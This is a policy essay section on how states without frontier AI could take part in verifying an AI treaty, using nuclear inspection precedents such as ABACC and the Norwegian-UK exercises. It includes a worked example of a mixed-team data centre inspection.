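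The exercises show that a state without the technology can help design the checks. British participants said the Norwegians had challenged some of their long-standing opinions. At a workshop in 2011, some delegates from 12 other non-nuclear states said disarmament inspections would be credible only if such states were involved. Russia has opposed their involvement because sensitive information could spread.

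### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In 1990, Brazil and Argentina both had uranium enrichment programmes, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That November they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. They founded a joint agency, ABACC, in July 1991. Five months later, they and ABACC signed an agreement that allowed the IAEA to inspect all their nuclear material as well. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

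Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, ABACC. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that each country appoints two of the four commissioners who govern the agency and supplies six of its 12 officers. The top two officials, one from each country, swap jobs every year. The inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced. They often work alongside IAEA inspectors.

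This is the best evidence that taking part in inspections can make a state readier to accept them. Each government opened its own sites and saw its neighbour's in return, and both were used to foreign inspectors by the time the IAEA agreement took effect in 1994. However, the civilian rule and fading rivalry that helped end Brazil's missile projects probably mattered too. The two countries might have accepted IAEA inspections without a joint agency, though perhaps more slowly.

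The arrangement suited two countries with similar programmes. Kenya has no large computing cluster to open in exchange for seeing an American one. Malaysia and Indonesia could copy the arrangement more easily by inspecting each other's data centres, and might prefer this to admitting American officials.

### What inspectors could check in AI

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, finds that nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model. But the board thinks outsiders could soon check how many chips a data centre has, where they are, and whether they are training a model or running an existing one. They might also be able to check where training data came from and whether a developer had carried out the safety tests it promised.

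Training runs could be declared much as rocket launches are. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible. A dishonest developer could still rent chips in a country outside the system.

Checking that the declaration is true is harder. Inspectors could visit, examine software records designed to resist forgery, or attach meters to the hardware. Employees could also report violations if the law protected them. Expert estimates of what it would take to build checks into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, at least between rival states. Until such checks exist, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips. An early agreement would therefore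 need many people to verify it. Scher took part in the board's expert discussion, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

### Tasks for states without frontier models

The simplest task is to report chip imports, which a customs service can do without AI expertise. Its records become more useful when someone compares them with another country's. For instance, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures for server trade helped reveal a possible smuggling route.

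States that lack the technology could also supply inspectors. The United States and China would each trust their own inspectors most, so inspectors from other countries would be most useful when the two disagreed.

A smaller number of states could host neutral test facilities. The UN board suggests data centres that the parties build and guard together, where they could run sensitive tests without revealing secrets to each other. The host would need reliable electricity and the trust of both sides. Singapore might qualify. The host's engineers would gain experience and its government some influence, since moving the facility would take years.

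Finally, states could sit on a board that decides whether a member has broken the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues propose that the network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company management, with the power to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If the network's membership stayed the same, Kenya and Singapore would help make decisions about American companies. The US government would have to accept a body far more powerful than the current network.

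In the participation test, these tasks mostly raise standing (R), and training adds something to access (A). The tasks may also raise the safety that a state adds by joining (S). If a Brazilian inspector helps catch a violation that the two leading powers would have missed or ignored, Brazil's membership has made Brazilians and everyone else safer.

### A data centre inspection by a mixed team

The following inspection is invented. It borrows its procedures from the Norwegian exercises and its limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An American company has a data centre in Malaysia with 1,000 H100s. It declares that 800 are running existing models for customers, and that the other 200 will spend 30 days training a new one. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 12 days:

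The limit: 1,000 chips × 12 days = 12,000 chip-days

The declared run: 200 chips × 30 days = 6,000 chip-days

All the chips training together: 1,000 chips × 30 days = 30,000 chip-days

The declared run is half the limit, but a secret run on every chip would be two and a half times the limit. The inspectors therefore have to check whether the 800 chips are really serving customers, which they can do without seeing the new model.

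The inspection team has a Kenyan leader and American, Chinese and Brazilian members. They count the chips and choose monitors at random from a stock that all four governments have examined. The operator's staff attach the monitors to the cables between groups of machines while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors add their own seals. Training a large model usually sends heavy, steady traffic between many machines, while answering customers' requests needs less. Each monitor shows green if the traffic and power use fit the declaration and red if they don't.

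| Who | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | The whole data centre and any notes the inspectors take out | The inspectors' private discussions |
| Malaysian officials | The declaration, chip count, lights and report | Customers' data and the new model |
| All four inspectors | The chips, serial numbers, cables, seals and lights | Customers' data, the new model and the raw measurements |
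| Compliance board | The declaration, the report, any dissent and the operator's reply | The site itself |

Malaysia decides who may enter, within limits it accepted when it joined. The team decides by majority whether the evidence fits the declaration, with the leader's vote breaking a tie, and any inspector can add a dissent. The compliance board then decides whether there has been a breach. Suppose it has nine members, including the United States and China, and needs six votes:

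Members other than the two powers: 9 − 2 = 7, enough to find a breach even if both object

Votes the two powers need from others: 6 − 2 = 4

If a monitor turns red, the board gives the company two days to explain, since an unusual job for a customer might have caused it. The company could keep its records private by having them examined by a program that both sides have checked and that reveals only the answer. Some recent chips have security features that make this possible, though the UN board warns that they probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state. If the explanation fails, the board can declare a breach, but only Malaysia, the company or the US government can stop the run.

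Even if every light stays green, the inspectors can't be sure the company has no undeclared cluster elsewhere. The company could also train a model at the inspected site for 30 days and continue at another. As in the warhead exercises, inspectors can only check what the host has declared. Finding undeclared clusters or training would depend on import records, electricity data and intelligence.

### Would inspections leak secrets?

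Companies would object that foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets. The UN board acknowledges that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal something strategic. But the team in the example includes a Chinese inspector, so the American operator already has to hide anything it would not want China to know. Adding a Kenyan and a Brazilian who see the same things creates little extra risk.

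The 2010 exercise suggests that a host that uses secrecy as an excuse is a bigger problem. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend settling detailed procedures before any visit, because a cautious host will otherwise restrict whatever it hasn't had time to consider. Before signing an AI agreement, members might have to agree on where the monitors go and what a red light means.

### Could excluded states supply enough skilled people?

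Staffing occasional visits looks manageable. In 2024, ABACC used 543 inspector-days for 173 inspections and design checks, or about three inspector-days each. At that rate, one visit a year to each of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips that Hawkins and colleagues found would take about 400 inspector-days. Many regions contain several data centres, so the real figure would be higher.

Continuous access would require far more work from inspectors. In 2024, moving used fuel at a single Brazilian nuclear plant required ABACC inspectors to be there almost constantly from April to September, which sharply raised the agency's workload for the year. Scher and colleagues' proposal would require that kind of presence at every large data centre until better monitoring devices existed.

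Expertise is harder to find than time. ABACC's general course for ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 took five days, partly because its inspectors come from the nuclear industry. Most excluded states have few engineers who have run a large AI cluster. Their inspectors could soon learn to count chips and check seals, but judging whether a monitor's software can be trusted takes years of experience. If only American and Chinese experts could do that, the other inspectors would be vouching for equipment they didn't understand. A regional group of states might share a few specialists, and CTBTO has had trainees from 74 states, which suggests that many governments will send people if someone else organises the training.

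### Could a major power control the inspectors?

A major power could dominate verification through its equipment. The UN board wants several countries to audit monitoring hardware and software for back doors. States can sometimes rely on a stronger state's tools without harm. The US national data centre supplied a new analysis program to the CTBTO, and 25 national centres helped to test it. Signatories can also check the CTBTO's conclusions against the raw data. But AI inspectors couldn't share raw measurements without the risk of revealing secrets, so joint design of the monitors, as in the Norwegian project, would have to provide most of the protection.

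Pressure on governments would be harder to prevent. The United States could threaten Kenya's chip supply if a Kenyan inspector reported an American company, and China could threaten its own partners. Secret board votes and fixed terms for inspectors would help a little. ABACC avoids much of this problem because Brazil and Argentina have equal representation and similar power over each other. Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't give smaller states that balance. It also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so inspectors from elsewhere could change very little.

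### Who would be inspected?

Inspections could also fall only on weaker states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are compulsory only for members without nuclear weapons. Singapore has offered to facilitate US checks, without reciprocal checks in the United States. If AI inspectors visited Malaysia and Brazil but never the United States, jobs on the inspection team would do little to make up for the unequal treatment.

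Choosing sites in proportion to their compute would have the opposite effect. Using Epoch AI's shares of the compute added since 2022, 100 inspections would be distributed roughly as follows:

United States: 72

China: 10

All other countries: 18

Such a rule would give excluded states a much better reason to take part, because their inspectors could check whether the leading developers were keeping their promises. The United States might accept such inspections, since it already admits chemical weapons inspectors, but it rejected visits to its biological facilities in 2001. If it refused again, it would be asking excluded states to help police one another while most of the world's AI compute went unchecked.
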